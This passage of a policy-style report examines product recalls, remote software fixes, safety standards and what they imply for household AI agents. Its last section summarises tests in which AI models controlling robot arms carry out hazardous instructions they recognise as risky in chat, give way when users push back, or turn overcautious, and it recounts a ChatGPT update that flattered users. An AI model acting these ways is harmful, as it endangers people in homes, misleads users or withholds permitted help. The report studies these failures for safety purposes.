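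A more recent case falls between the two. In November 2025, Tesla recalled about 10,500 Powerwall 2 home batteries that could overheat. It remotely discharged nearly all the affected units that were online, which made them much less likely to catch fire, but each owner still needed a replacement battery.

### Which delays the updates shortened

In both the Nest and Samsung recalls, the software update mainly shortened the correction stage. Samsung's washers had been on sale for about 18 months before the recall, close to the 600 days that toy makers averaged when a recall followed an injury or damage. CPSC's notice doesn't date the 51 reports, so it is unclear how much of that time Samsung spent detecting the fault and how much deciding what to do. Nest found its fault sooner because of a laboratory test, which the maker of an unconnected alarm could also have run.

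Being able to correct its alarms remotely may have helped Nest act before the decision stage was over. The company disabled the feature without waiting to agree on a recall with the CPSC. The maker of an ordinary alarm could have stopped sales the same day, but the alarms already installed would have stayed dangerous at least until the public announcement.

### Completion rates for remote and workshop repairs

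CPSC's notices don't report how many alarms or washers received the update, so the best figures come from cars. According to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), 61 percent of the vehicles that major makers recalled between 2010 and 2022 had been repaired by the fifth quarter of the recall. The rate was about 80 percent when the remedy was ready within 60 days and about 50 percent when it took a year.

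NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025 lists 12 Tesla recalls, each after eight quarters of reporting. Tesla fixed five of them remotely, covering 1.87 million cars, with completion rates from 96.5 to 99.7 percent. Four required a workshop visit and covered about 21,000 cars, with completion rates from 69.4 to 88.7 percent. Weighted by recall size, the averages are 98.6 percent for remote repairs and 85 percent for workshop repairs. The other three recalls covered fewer than 200 cars in total.

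NHTSA warns against comparing recalls, because vehicle age and parts supply affect the results. Comparing Tesla's remote repairs with its own workshop recalls avoids some of this problem, and it suggests that remote repair raises the completion rate by about 14 percentage points. Tesla's remote repairs beat the 61 percent average for all makers by 38 points, but remote repair probably explains only part of that gap, because Tesla's workshop recalls also did much better than the average.

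About 26,000 of the cars due a remote repair hadn't received it after two years. NHTSA includes recalls with remote remedies on its list of high-risk recalls to monitor, alongside those for air bags and new technology. NHTSA officials told GAO in 2024 that such recalls are becoming more common. Repair rates for household products would probably be lower than Tesla's, because Tesla's cars have their own mobile connection, while a washer depends on its owner's Wi-Fi.

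### Waymo's repairs that did not hold

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has ideal conditions for correcting faults remotely. It owns and monitors all its cars and installs the updates itself, so it has no outside owners to notify. Even so, some faults have persisted after updates meant to fix them.

On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. With the new method, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car stopped for a school bus as an obstruction and drove the car past the bus while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and every car had a fix by 17 November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo decided to issue a recall on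 2 December and filed it on 10 December.

Waymo took 56 days to get from the first known case to a fix on every car. Delivering the update took only 12 of those days, so an instant update would still have left more than six weeks in which Waymo had to find the cause, write a change and test it.

When Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, the company said that its fixes were sufficient and that it would not do so, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district had recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses, five of them after the company had said updates would solve the problem, The Robot Report found.

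At least one later case had a cause other than the August regression. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents. An update that removed the regression could not have prevented the assistant's mistake. A home robot that relies on remote operators could fail in the same way.

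On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the repair was complete. The repair did not end the problem, but it could have made incidents less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, so more incidents could have accumulated afterwards even at a lower rate.

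Waymo has also announced recalls before it had a repair. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water, slowed down and drove into it. That day Waymo restricted where its cars could drive in wet conditions, and four days later it decided on a recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On 11 May, NHTSA wrote that the remedy was "currently under development" and required an amended report (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026).

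Freeway construction zones were harder. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into construction zones. The company limited freeway driving until it had made operational changes, but in May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on 8 June to issue a recall, and updated the cars between 16 and 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

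Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. California then barred them from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company filed another recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles, and still had no final repair by the end of the month. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

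| Waymo fault | First known event | Remote step | Recall filed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 22 September 2025 | Update, 5–17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 | More incidents and an NHTSA inquiry |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Driving limits, same day | 1 May 2026 | No repair yet when filed |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Update, 16–29 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Cars entered closed lanes again from October |
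| Closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | Freeway trips stopped in November | 19 November 2026 | No final repair by 30 November |

The evidence on the decision stage is more encouraging. Waymo decided on these recalls four days after the first flood event, 58 days after the first construction event and 71 days after the first school-bus event. Carmakers averaged 282 days from awareness to recall. But Waymo watches its own fleet, and federal investigators were already looking into the school-bus cases. A company that sells agents to households would have less information and probably less scrutiny.

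### Repairing behaviour instead of a part

If an oven's relay sticks, engineers can design a better one and switch it on and off 100,000 times to test it. The new relay is unlikely to affect the oven door. In a system that makes decisions, though, changing one part can disrupt another, as Waymo's August release shows. The feature that kept cars out of the way of buses had worked acceptably for some time until engineers changed the predictions that fed into it.

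A household agent built on a general model would have the same weakness, probably in a worse form. The same model interprets requests about the oven, the front door and the children's homework, so training it to be more careful with one could change how it handles the others. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and it became more flattering and even endorsed bad ideas. The company's automated evaluations and small user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

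Suppose an assistant misunderstands "turn it off" once in every 10,000 attempts, and its maker thinks it has fixed the fault. By the rule of three, the maker needs 30,000 trials without an error to be 95 percent confident that the new version fails less often, and 300,000 to be as confident that it fails less than a tenth as often. Checking 500 other behaviours to the 1-in-10,000 standard would take another 15 million trials.

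A company could run that many trials in simulation, but making them resemble real homes is harder. The failures in Waymo's construction zones involved missed ramp signs in one city and gaps between cones in another, and a test built around the signs would not have caught the problem with the cones. A home assistant would face accents, interruptions and appliances that its developers had never tried.

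Software without AI has this problem too. Ford recalled Maverick pickup trucks because the rear camera image could freeze, and dealers installed a software update to fix it. In October 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry after five owners complained that the image still froze. A frozen picture is easy to recognise, but an owner whose assistant misunderstands one command in 10,000 would have little chance of noticing whether a repair had worked.

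### Devices that an update cannot reach

Offline products cause less trouble when the agent runs in a company's data centre. Replacing a faulty model there fixes every speaker that uses it at once, and a speaker that is offline can't use the model anyway. Nest's alarms and Samsung's washers, by contrast, kept working and stayed dangerous without a connection. The same would be true of a robot that runs its model on board, or a heater that stored a bad schedule from an assistant before the model was corrected. The maker would need to find the owners of such products by the usual means.

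### Fixes that leave no public record

Waymo filed its school-bus recall after every car had the update. The recall therefore changed nothing on the road, but outsiders know from the filing when the fault began, what caused it and how long the repair took. One of Waymo's November recalls, for cars that failed to obey police hand signals, also came after the update. Waymo had finished that update on 6 November, 13 days before it filed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

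A company could also send the update and say nothing. One petitioner alleges that Ford knew low oil pressure at idle was destroying some of its 7.3-litre engines and released software that raised the idle speed, but did not recall the vehicles or tell their owners. NHTSA opened a review in October 2026 and has not ruled on the claim.

A household agent's frequent updates would make a safety fix easier to hide. Nobody outside Google, for instance, could judge whether any of the bugs it fixed in Gemini for Home in November 2026 had ever left a heater on. Silent fixes also leave other firms without a warning. If one speaker maker finds that a model mishandles oven commands, every other company using that model needs to know.

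Companies have good reasons not to announce every change, but these don't justify keeping a hazard from the regulator. An agent's maker may correct hundreds of small errors a month, and owners who got a notice for each would soon ignore them all. Publicising a security flaw before every device has the update could also help attackers. A maker could report a hazard to the regulator privately at once and publish the details after the update, as Waymo effectively did.

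### Staged release and rollback

Staged release means sending an update to a small share of homes first and watching what happens. Suppose an update causes one dangerous event a day for every 10,000 homes, and staff need 20 events to recognise the pattern and then a week to withdraw the update.

| First release | Events per day | Time to 20 events | Events before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million homes | 100 | About 5 hours | About 720 |
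| 10,000 homes | 1 | 20 days | About 27 |

The small release takes much longer to expose the fault but does far less damage. But it won't expose rare faults. If the update caused one event a day for every million homes, a trial in 10,000 homes would produce one every 100 days, and the company would almost certainly go on to a full release.

Staging is harder to justify when the update is a repair. If the old fault also causes one event a day for every 10,000 homes, the 990,000 homes outside the trial would have about 1,980 more events during those 20 days. Waymo took 12 days to roll out its school-bus fix, and police issued the last related citation on the ninth day. Staging therefore suits feature updates better than urgent repairs, unless the company can turn off the dangerous function everywhere while it tests the fix in a few homes.

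Rollback, which means returning to the previous version, is faster because that version already exists, as long as the company has kept a working copy. But rollback only helps if an update introduced the fault. Waymo's school-bus problem began with a particular release, but its flood and construction recalls covered software going back to March 2022, so for those two there may have been no safe version to return to. The previous version may also lack safety fixes made since.

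### When switching off is the hazard

Waymo could turn off a dangerous function at little risk to anyone, because a taxi can take a slower route instead of the freeway and stay parked in bad weather. Nest's decision was also easy, because an alarm that no longer responds to waving is still a good alarm. Tesla's was harder, because discharging a battery to prevent a house fire also leaves it unable to run a medical device during a power cut.

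Shutting down a household agent remotely can be dangerous if it leaves the home in an unsafe state. Suppose an assistant lowers the heating to 10°C when a family goes out, and the company disables its heating control that afternoon in January. If the thermostat keeps its last setting, the house will still be at 10°C when they come home, and an elderly relative who has always used voice control may not know how to change it. A robot that obeys a shutdown command while helping someone out of a chair could cause a fall.

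A manufacturer could reduce these risks before sale by giving each function a safe fallback. The thermostat could return to a fixed schedule, and a robot could finish lowering the person before it stopped. Switches and knobs that work without the agent would also help.

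## How long safety standards take, and whether they reduce injuries

Manual switches and safe fallbacks cost money, and a manufacturer can leave them out unless a standard requires them. A good standard also takes effect before any of the four stages of delay, because a product built to it should not need recalling for the hazard it covers. But binding standards have often taken many years to write, and the ones backed by good evidence cover physical objects that stay the same after sale.

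### When the CPSC may write a rule

The CPSC must defer to a voluntary standard that is adequate and that firms are likely to follow. It can write a rule only if it has evidence that the standard is too weak or that many firms ignore it, and much of that evidence consists of injuries that happened while the standard was in place.

In 1981 Congress made it harder for the agency to issue rules. The agency must now weigh a rule's costs and benefits, assess the alternatives and explain why it rejected them. According to GAO, it must also find that the rule is reasonably necessary and is the "least burdensome" one that would adequately reduce the risk. Manufacturers can challenge those findings in court, for example by arguing that a warning label would have been enough.

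Some of this caution is sensible. A company's engineers usually know the product better than the regulator, a bad rule binds every firm at once, and voluntary standards have sometimes worked very well. But the process is so demanding that the agency hardly uses it. Between 2016 and 2020 the CPSC finalised 35 mandatory standards, more than half of them revisions of existing ones, and GAO found that none had gone through the 1981 process. Congress had provided other routes, such as a 2008 law that ordered the agency to turn voluntary standards for cribs, strollers and other infant products into binding rules and let it skip the 1981 findings.

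For everything else, staff mostly try to improve the voluntary standards. From 2016, they helped develop 71 to 78 of these a year. A binding rule for a new kind of product would probably need either an act of Congress or several years of work on the findings required since 1981.

### Refrigerators, dressers and table saws

Refrigerators once had latches that opened only from the outside. Children playing in discarded ones could shut themselves in and suffocate, and by the early 1950s several states had restricted dumping refrigerators with their doors on. Congress passed the Refrigerator Safety Act in August 1956, which applied to refrigerators made after 30 October 1958.

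Government researchers used the interval to observe 201 children aged two to five in a mock refrigerator, and found that about a quarter made little or no effort to get out. The resulting standard required doors to open from inside with a push of no more than 15 pounds, which manufacturers could achieve cheaply with magnetic seals. The law did nothing about the latched refrigerators already in homes and dumps, so the danger declined only as they wore out. In 2025 the CPSC rescinded old refrigerator safety requirements covering models that nobody had made for over 50 years, according to Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”*.

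Safety standards for dressers took much longer. A small child who pulls out the drawers and climbs on them can bring the chest down. The first death that the CPSC later linked to an IKEA chest happened in 1989, and a voluntary stability standard for dressers appeared in 2000. IKEA's popular Malm chests did not meet it, but the company could legally sell them.

In 2014 IKEA Malm chests of drawers fell on two toddlers and killed them. In July 2015 IKEA offered free kits for fixing about 27 million chests to a wall. The kits worked only if owners drilled into their walls, and they did not make the chests themselves more stable. A third toddler died under a Malm in February 2016, and that June IKEA recalled 29 million chests, offering a refund as one remedy. In May 2017 another child died under a recalled Malm, and his parents said they had not known about the recall.

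The CPSC began work on a rule for chests of drawers in November 2017 and finished it five years later, a rare case of the agency completing the 1981 process. Within weeks, Congress passed the STURDY Act, which called for tests that simulate a child of up to 60 pounds, with the drawers open and loaded and the chest standing on carpet. The agency then replaced its rule with a stronger version of the voluntary standard, which became binding on 1 September 2023.

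The CPSC still has no rule requiring table saws to protect users from blade contact. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* dates SawStop's safety system, which stops the blade when it detects contact with flesh, to 1999. The system's inventors petitioned the CPSC in April 2003 to require such protection on all table saws. The commission voted to grant the petition in July 2006 but lost its quorum days later. According to CPSC (2025), it formally began a rulemaking on 11 October 2011, proposed a rule on 12 May 2017, published a further notice on 1 November 2023 and withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025. Any new attempt would have to start with a new proposal.

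In the proposed rule's test, a probe standing in for a finger moved towards the spinning blade at one metre per second, and the saw passed if the blade cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. CPSC estimated in 2017 that the benefits would exceed the costs by more than $600 million a year. The dispute was mainly about price and patents. CPSC now argues that the rule would have mandated a single patented technology and given its foreign owner a monopoly. SawStop had promised in 2024 to open one important patent to everyone if the rule took effect, although it held others. ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles* reported that consumer advocates called the withdrawal of this and other proposals "politics and cruelty" and predicted more amputations.

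| Product | Starting point | Binding rule in force | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators | Early 1950s, state limits on dumping | October 1958 | Roughly 5 to 8 |
| Dressers | 1989, first death later linked to an IKEA chest | September 2023 | 34 |
| Dressers | 2014, first two deaths under a Malm | September 2023 | 9 |
| Table saws | April 2003, petition | None by December 2026 | More than 23 |

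Three products are too few to establish a typical delay, and these three are well known partly because their histories were bad. But the order of their delays suggests that cost and procedure affect how long a rule takes. The refrigerator rule was cheap to meet and came from Congress, while the table-saw rule was expensive and had to go through the 1981 process.

### Did the standards reduce injuries?

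The best evidence that safety standards reduce injuries comes from child-resistant packaging and lighters. The United States has required cigarette lighters to be child-resistant since July 1994. In the safety test, at least 85 percent of a panel of children aged about three and a half to four must fail to work the lighter.

CPSC staff later evaluated the lighter standard using fire department records from 1985–87 and 1997–99. They compared fires started by children under five, whom the standard protects, with fires started by older children. Falling smoking rates and better smoke alarms should have affected both groups, so a larger drop among the younger children suggests that the lighters made a difference. Fires started by the younger children fell by 58 percent relative to those started by the older group. The staff estimated that the standard prevented 3,300 fires and 100 deaths in 1998.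 If the lighters were also too stiff for some six-year-olds, the true effect was larger.

Infant walkers, wheeled frames that let a baby move around before it can walk, are a harder case because researchers had no such comparison group. *Infant Walker–Related Injuries in the United States* (Sims, Chounthirath and colleagues, 2018) used NEISS records to count more than 230,000 walker-related emergency visits by children under 15 months from 1990 to 2014. Most of the injuries came from falls down stairs. The annual number of injuries fell 84.5 percent, from 20,650 in 1990 to 3,201 in 2003, and injuries from falls down stairs fell 91 percent. In those years the industry adopted a voluntary standard that required walkers to stop at the edge of a step, and the Lincoln Daily News report of the study attributes most of the decline to that standard.

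The mandatory standard for walkers came in 2010. The average number of injuries was 22.7 percent lower in the four years after it than in the four years before, according to HealthDay (2018). The drop was statistically significant, but injuries had already been declining. They fell by 38 percent between 2003 and 2014, and a steady decline at that pace would produce a drop of about 16 percent between two adjacent four-year periods. Sims and colleagues also point to falling use of walkers and to old models disappearing from homes. The rule's contribution could therefore be small.

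Baby walkers are the best argument for the deference rule, since the voluntary standard seems to have reduced injuries far more than the law that followed. They also show the rule's limits, because about 2,000 babies were still going to hospital each year. Sims and colleagues support a ban on walkers.

### The dispute over safety caps

Child-resistant caps on medicine bottles have the longest record and have drawn the most serious criticism. The US government required them for aspirin in 1972 and for most oral prescription drugs in 1974. CDC, the US public health agency, reported that deaths of children under five from aspirin and its substitutes fell 69 percent, from 58 in 1970 to 18 in 1978.

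Before-and-after figures like these include the effects of everything else that changed, as well as the cap. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether poisonings fell faster than the existing trend predicted. He found no downward shift for products with safety caps. He attributed this partly to parents who left the caps off. He also argued that the caps had a "lulling effect", in which parents who thought their medicines were childproof became less careful with all of them, so poisonings rose for related products without safety caps.

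Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the CPSC, reached the opposite conclusion. In a 1996 paper he modelled children's deaths from oral prescription drugs, controlling for the long-term trend and for how much medicine people were taking. He estimated that the caps had cut the death rate by up to 45 percent from its projected level, which meant about 460 fewer children's deaths between 1974 and 1992. In a later paper he estimated a 34 percent reduction for aspirin. The raw fall for aspirin was 69 percent, so his figures support Viscusi's point that the raw numbers exaggerate the caps' effect.

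Rodgers worked for the agency that enforced the rule, which is a reason to check his assumptions, but his choice of outcome seems better. Almost every death is recorded, while counts of poisonings depend on whether parents call a poison centre. He also had many more years of data. Poisonings from unprotected products could have risen even if parents were as careful as before, because sales of acetaminophen, an aspirin substitute, grew in the 1970s and could have put more bottles in homes. CDC's figures show that emergency visits for all unregulated products rose only from 3.2 to 3.3 per 1,000 young children, though a category that broad could hide a larger increase for painkillers.

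The two economists may both be partly right. Suppose that any child can open an ordinary bottle, that a safety cap defeats 80 percent of children, and that parents leave half the bottles open:

remaining poisonings = 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 60 percent of the old number

The caps would still cut poisonings by 40 percent despite widespread carelessness. The benefit would disappear only if parents also became so careless that children got hold of bottles two thirds more often.

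The lulling effect could matter more for household AI agents than it did for caps. An assistant that reliably turns off forgotten hobs would give people a good reason to stop checking. Its rare failures would then go unnoticed for longer, and some people would also stop checking in kitchens that have no assistant.

| Standard | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Child-resistant lighters (1994) | Under-fives against older children, before and after | 58% fewer fires |
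| Walkers, voluntary standard | 1990 against 2003, no comparison group | 84.5% fewer injuries, from all causes |
| Walkers, mandatory standard (2010) | Four years before against four years after | 22.7% fewer injuries, perhaps mostly the existing trend |
| Caps on prescription drugs (1974) | Deaths against the projected trend | Up to 45% fewer deaths |
| Caps on aspirin (1972) | Deaths against the projected trend | 34% fewer deaths in Rodgers's model |
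| Caps on aspirin (1972) | Poisonings against the projected trend | No reduction in Viscusi's model |

### What the successful standards had in common

Each successful standard covered a physical property that a laboratory could test, such as whether a door opens when pushed with 15 pounds of force. The people who wrote the standard also knew who the victims would be, including their age, and could watch children of that age try to open a bottle or work a lighter. The product did not change after it left the factory, so each design needed only one test.

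A standard based on a testable property may not reduce injuries if that property is too far removed from them. Many jurisdictions require cigarettes that tend to go out when nobody is smoking them, a property that laboratories can test. The evidence that this prevents deaths is mixed. *The Impact of Reduced Fire Risk Cigarettes Regulation on Residential Fire Incidents*, an Australian study, cites several favourable results but also an analysis of the 50 US states that found no significant effect on fire deaths.

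Electronic cigarettes show how a safety standard can become less effective when product designs change. A 2015 US law required child-resistant packaging for liquid nicotine, and research found that young children's exposures to e-cigarettes fell between January 2015 and April 2017. The market then shifted to disposable and cartridge-based devices. *Pediatric Nicotine Exposures Reported to US Poison Centers* found that exposures among children under six had risen by 242.9 percent over its study period, with many children now activating the devices and inhaling. The law covered bottles of liquid nicotine, but the hazard was now in the devices. This shift took a few years, whereas the software in a household agent can change as much in a month.

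Standards also allow recalls before anyone gets hurt, because staff can cite a violation without proving a defect. The injury studies miss this benefit. According to Product Safety Letter, nearly half of the CPSC's recalls in 2025 involved products that broke federal rules, up from about 14 percent between 2016 and 2020, and those 208 recalls had only two reported minor injuries and no reported deaths. Some of those products might never have hurt anyone, but the figures suggest that a clear rule can remove much of the delay in detecting hazards.

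### Standards for home robots

The main standard for robots that help people at home is ISO 13482, a voluntary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The first edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers robots that fetch things, assist a person's movements or carry people. It deals with batteries, stability, collisions, stopping, speed and force. According to the standard, there was no complete and internationally accepted data at the time on how hard a robot can hit someone before causing pain or injury.

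A second edition has been in preparation for years. The draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), adds requirements on cyber security and data protection. It defines a hazardous force as one that creates an unacceptable risk, which leaves much to the manufacturer's risk assessment. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, objects that the update sets no limits and proposes no test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together. The draft does include tests for simpler things, such as braking distance.

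UL, an American safety-testing company, has a separate standard called UL 3300. UL (2020) announced the first version that August, covering how a robot moves, fire and electric shock, tampering, and the kinds of people and places around it. The current edition, UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), excludes robots that move or steady people in the home, so it would not cover a robot that helps someone out of bed.

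Humanoids are even harder to write standards for, because a robot on two legs has to keep adjusting to stay upright. An IEEE study group (2025) found that most existing standards assume a robot is fixed in place or stable when still. Cutting the power makes an ordinary robot arm safe, but it can make a humanoid fall on the person who pressed the stop button. ISO is writing a standard for robots that must balance, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Work started in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by the components supplier Novanta, so the standard might appear in mid-2028. It will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and for household robots it refers readers back to standards such as ISO 13482.

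Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported that neither the humanoid standard nor the new ISO 13482 had been published by September 2026. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so manufacturers will have to meet its legal requirements without a finished technical standard for walking robots. The trade site Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* describes China's 2026 standard as the only complete national one written for humanoids. It reports that certification under the Chinese standard covers the robot's intelligence, while North American certification covers the place where the robot works. It is too early for evidence on whether the Chinese standard prevents injuries.

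| Standard | State in 2026 | Homes | Notable exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, first edition | In force since 2014, voluntary | Yes | Toys, medical robots |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Final approval, unpublished in September | Yes | Toys, cleaning robots with their own standards |
| UL 3300 | Current edition published April 2025 | Some robots | Toys, robot vacuums, robots that move or steady people |
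| ISO 25785-1, for self-balancing robots | Committee draft | No | All household robots |

An assistant with no body, such as Alexa+ on a speaker, isn't a robot under any of these. ASTM International, an American standards body, published guidance on the safety of connected consumer products in 2021, but the guide gives advice on assessing risks and doesn't set a pass mark for an assistant's decisions.

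### Testing a decision

ISO 13482 addresses a robot's decisions only briefly. In the 2024 draft, the requirements on autonomous decisions and actions take up about one page of more than 120, while those on the robot's motion take up about eight. *Robots at your service*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, gives the example of a robot that carries people, which should make sure its passenger is properly seated before it moves off. An engineer can test that decision because it was listed in advance and has a right answer.

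Requests in a home are much less predictable. Suppose someone at the stove tells a robot to "put that down over there", and it sets a pan of hot oil on a low table beside a toddler. The robot could stay within every limit on speed and force, keep its balance and stop on command, and still cause a serious burn. Nearly every user in a home is untrained, and *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather's presentation for ASTM, lists untrained users among the risks that current standards overlook.

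Testing such behaviour is possible in principle. Children also behave differently from one another, and the lighter test handles this with a panel and a pass rate. A standard for agents could present a large set of household requests and require a minimum share of safe responses. But 85 percent is an acceptable pass rate for a lighter because most children never get hold of one, and parents provide further protection. An assistant carrying out millions of actions a day would need a failure rate of around one in 10,000 or lower. By the rule of three, showing this would take at least 30,000 error-free trials after each update. A company that updated its model monthly would release about 36 versions in the three years ISO has allowed for its humanoid standard.

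It may be easier to put the limit on the appliance. An oven could switch itself off after a set number of hours, whoever or whatever turned it on, and a heater could refuse any setting above a safe temperature. A laboratory can test these limits, and updates can't change them if the manufacturer builds them into the hardware. A robot's arm could likewise have a force limit that works independently of the AI model. These limits wouldn't solve the problem of the pan of hot oil, and they wouldn't help with a talking toy, where the danger is in the conversation.

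## What tests and incidents show about household AI agents

An oven that switches itself off protects a family whatever an AI agent decides, but many household hazards have no such safeguard. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to measure agents' decisions by giving AI models control of robot arms and simulated kitchens. The first field cases appeared over the same period, and people looking for faults found most of them.

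### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 91 simulated tabletop scenes in which following the instruction would cause harm, for example by shutting a microwave door on a cat. They drew the hazards from British housing standards, home-insurance surveys and an international guide to child safety. Twelve AI models that can read both images and text each controlled a robot arm in every scene. No task could be completed safely, so the right response was always to refuse.

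The researchers also showed the models the same scenes and requests without letting them control the arm, and asked whether carrying out the requests would be risky. Ten of the twelve judged more than 87 percent of the requests risky. When they controlled the arm, only two refused more than 70 percent of the time. Across all twelve models, 27 percent of attempts ended in a refusal, 37 percent in harm and 35 percent in failure, usually because the model couldn't do the task.

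| Model | Judged the request risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 88% | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93% | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 89% | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI, cheaper) | 96% | 13% | 63% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (Alibaba) | 93% | 3% | 3% | 94% |

Medicines and cleaning products were the worst category. Models were asked to put a closed bottle next to food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten. They refused 7 percent of the time, caused harm in 61 percent of attempts, and mentioned the hazard in only 8 percent. Injury records would probably miss the robot's part in a resulting injury, because a hospital would record only the pills.

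In about half of the harmful attempts, the model's output included no mention of the victim or the hazard. Adding a reminder that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings cut the rate of harm from 37 to 30 percent.

The simulator doesn't model heat, fire or breakage. "Harm" means that a dangerous arrangement came about, such as medicine ending up within a baby's reach. Most such arrangements in real homes would hurt nobody. Every scene was designed to be dangerous, so the 37 percent figure doesn't show how often ordinary requests would go wrong.

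*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models on five hazardous tasks, in simulation and on a physical robot. The tasks included putting a can of compressed air on a burner and a lithium power bank into a pot of water. The models refused 72 percent of the requests when a user typed them. When the models steered the gripper, they refused 19 percent in simulation and 18 percent of 612 trials on the physical robot. The close match between the simulated and physical results is good evidence that simulation can predict how often models will refuse, at least for these tasks. In 174 runs where a model complied with the burner request, the model's output never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models mention those dangers in text. Each task had only one wording, though, and the main measure was refusal, which doesn't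 show how often the robot managed to do the damage.

In a third experiment, *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven tasks, five of them in a family kitchen. The settings ranged from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. Unsafe actions rose from 14 percent in chat to 47 percent with the arm, and from 14 to 52 percent in the kitchen tasks. In one task, the only free place for a knife was a child's toy box. Models put it there in 4 of 240 single-answer tests, but in 69 of 120 tests in which they worked step by step.

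However, the whole increase came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The OpenAI and Anthropic models showed no measurable rise, and OpenAI's acted unsafely in at most 10 percent of attempts in any setting. GPT-6 Astra was also tested in the microwave experiment, where it caused harm in 39 percent of attempts. Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the gap. Alt always put the clue to the hazard in the model's input, often as a label or a written record, and let the robot speak to the person giving the order. Chang and colleagues hid many hazards in the picture, and Alt's kitchen tasks included nothing like their worst category, medicine near a child.

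In both experiments, the choice of model mattered a great deal. A company building a cheap home robot has an obvious reason to pick a cheap or free model, and on this evidence those models are the most likely to go ahead.

A manufacturer would also add safety instructions and checks, which most of these tests left out. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) proposes checking whether an instruction is safe before the arm moves. Without that check, GPT-6 Astra refused in none of 15 trials on three household tasks and completed the harmful action in four. The tests therefore measure the model more than a finished product, but no manufacturer in these experiments had to show that its finished product did better.

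This is still the most hopeful evidence so far for the detection stage. A company could find the medicine failure in a simulator before any child got near a bottle, which no maker of cribs or dressers could do so cheaply. But the company has to test the model while it controls the arm, because questions and answers alone would lead the company to conclude that its model recognises about nine hazards in ten.

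### Stoves left on and people who disagree

A household agent can cause harm even when the request is harmless, for example by forgetting to turn something off. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested for such failures in 161 simulated household scenarios containing 388 risks. Three quarters of the risks called for a precaution after a risky step, such as switching off the burner once the noodles were cooked. The leading models of the time completed fewer than 40 percent of the tasks safely, though newer models would presumably do better.

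The remedy's side effect may persist after these scores are out of date. When the researchers told the models to list the hazards before planning, safety improved by an average of 9.3 percent, but the success rate fell by 9.4 percent. Alt also found signs that the safest models were overcautious when nothing was wrong. An assistant that keeps refusing to heat soup will annoy its owner, and the company may loosen the safety setting again under pressure from customers.

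Language models could also watch a home for trouble, for instance by searching device logs. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could spot problems in 4,400 records of smart-home activity, such as a heater and an air conditioner running together or a kitchen tap left on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 66 percent of the time when a single snapshot showed the problem, and 58 percent when it had to follow events over time. The faults were all simulated, and stronger models have appeared since. But a company searching its logs would need to find the sort of pattern that develops over time, where the score was lower.

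Conflicting instructions are another problem. When a model declined a dangerous request in Alt's experiment, a scripted person pushed back as many as three times, first reassuring the model, then claiming responsibility for the decision, and finally repeating the request. Models gave way about twice as often when they controlled a robot as in chat.

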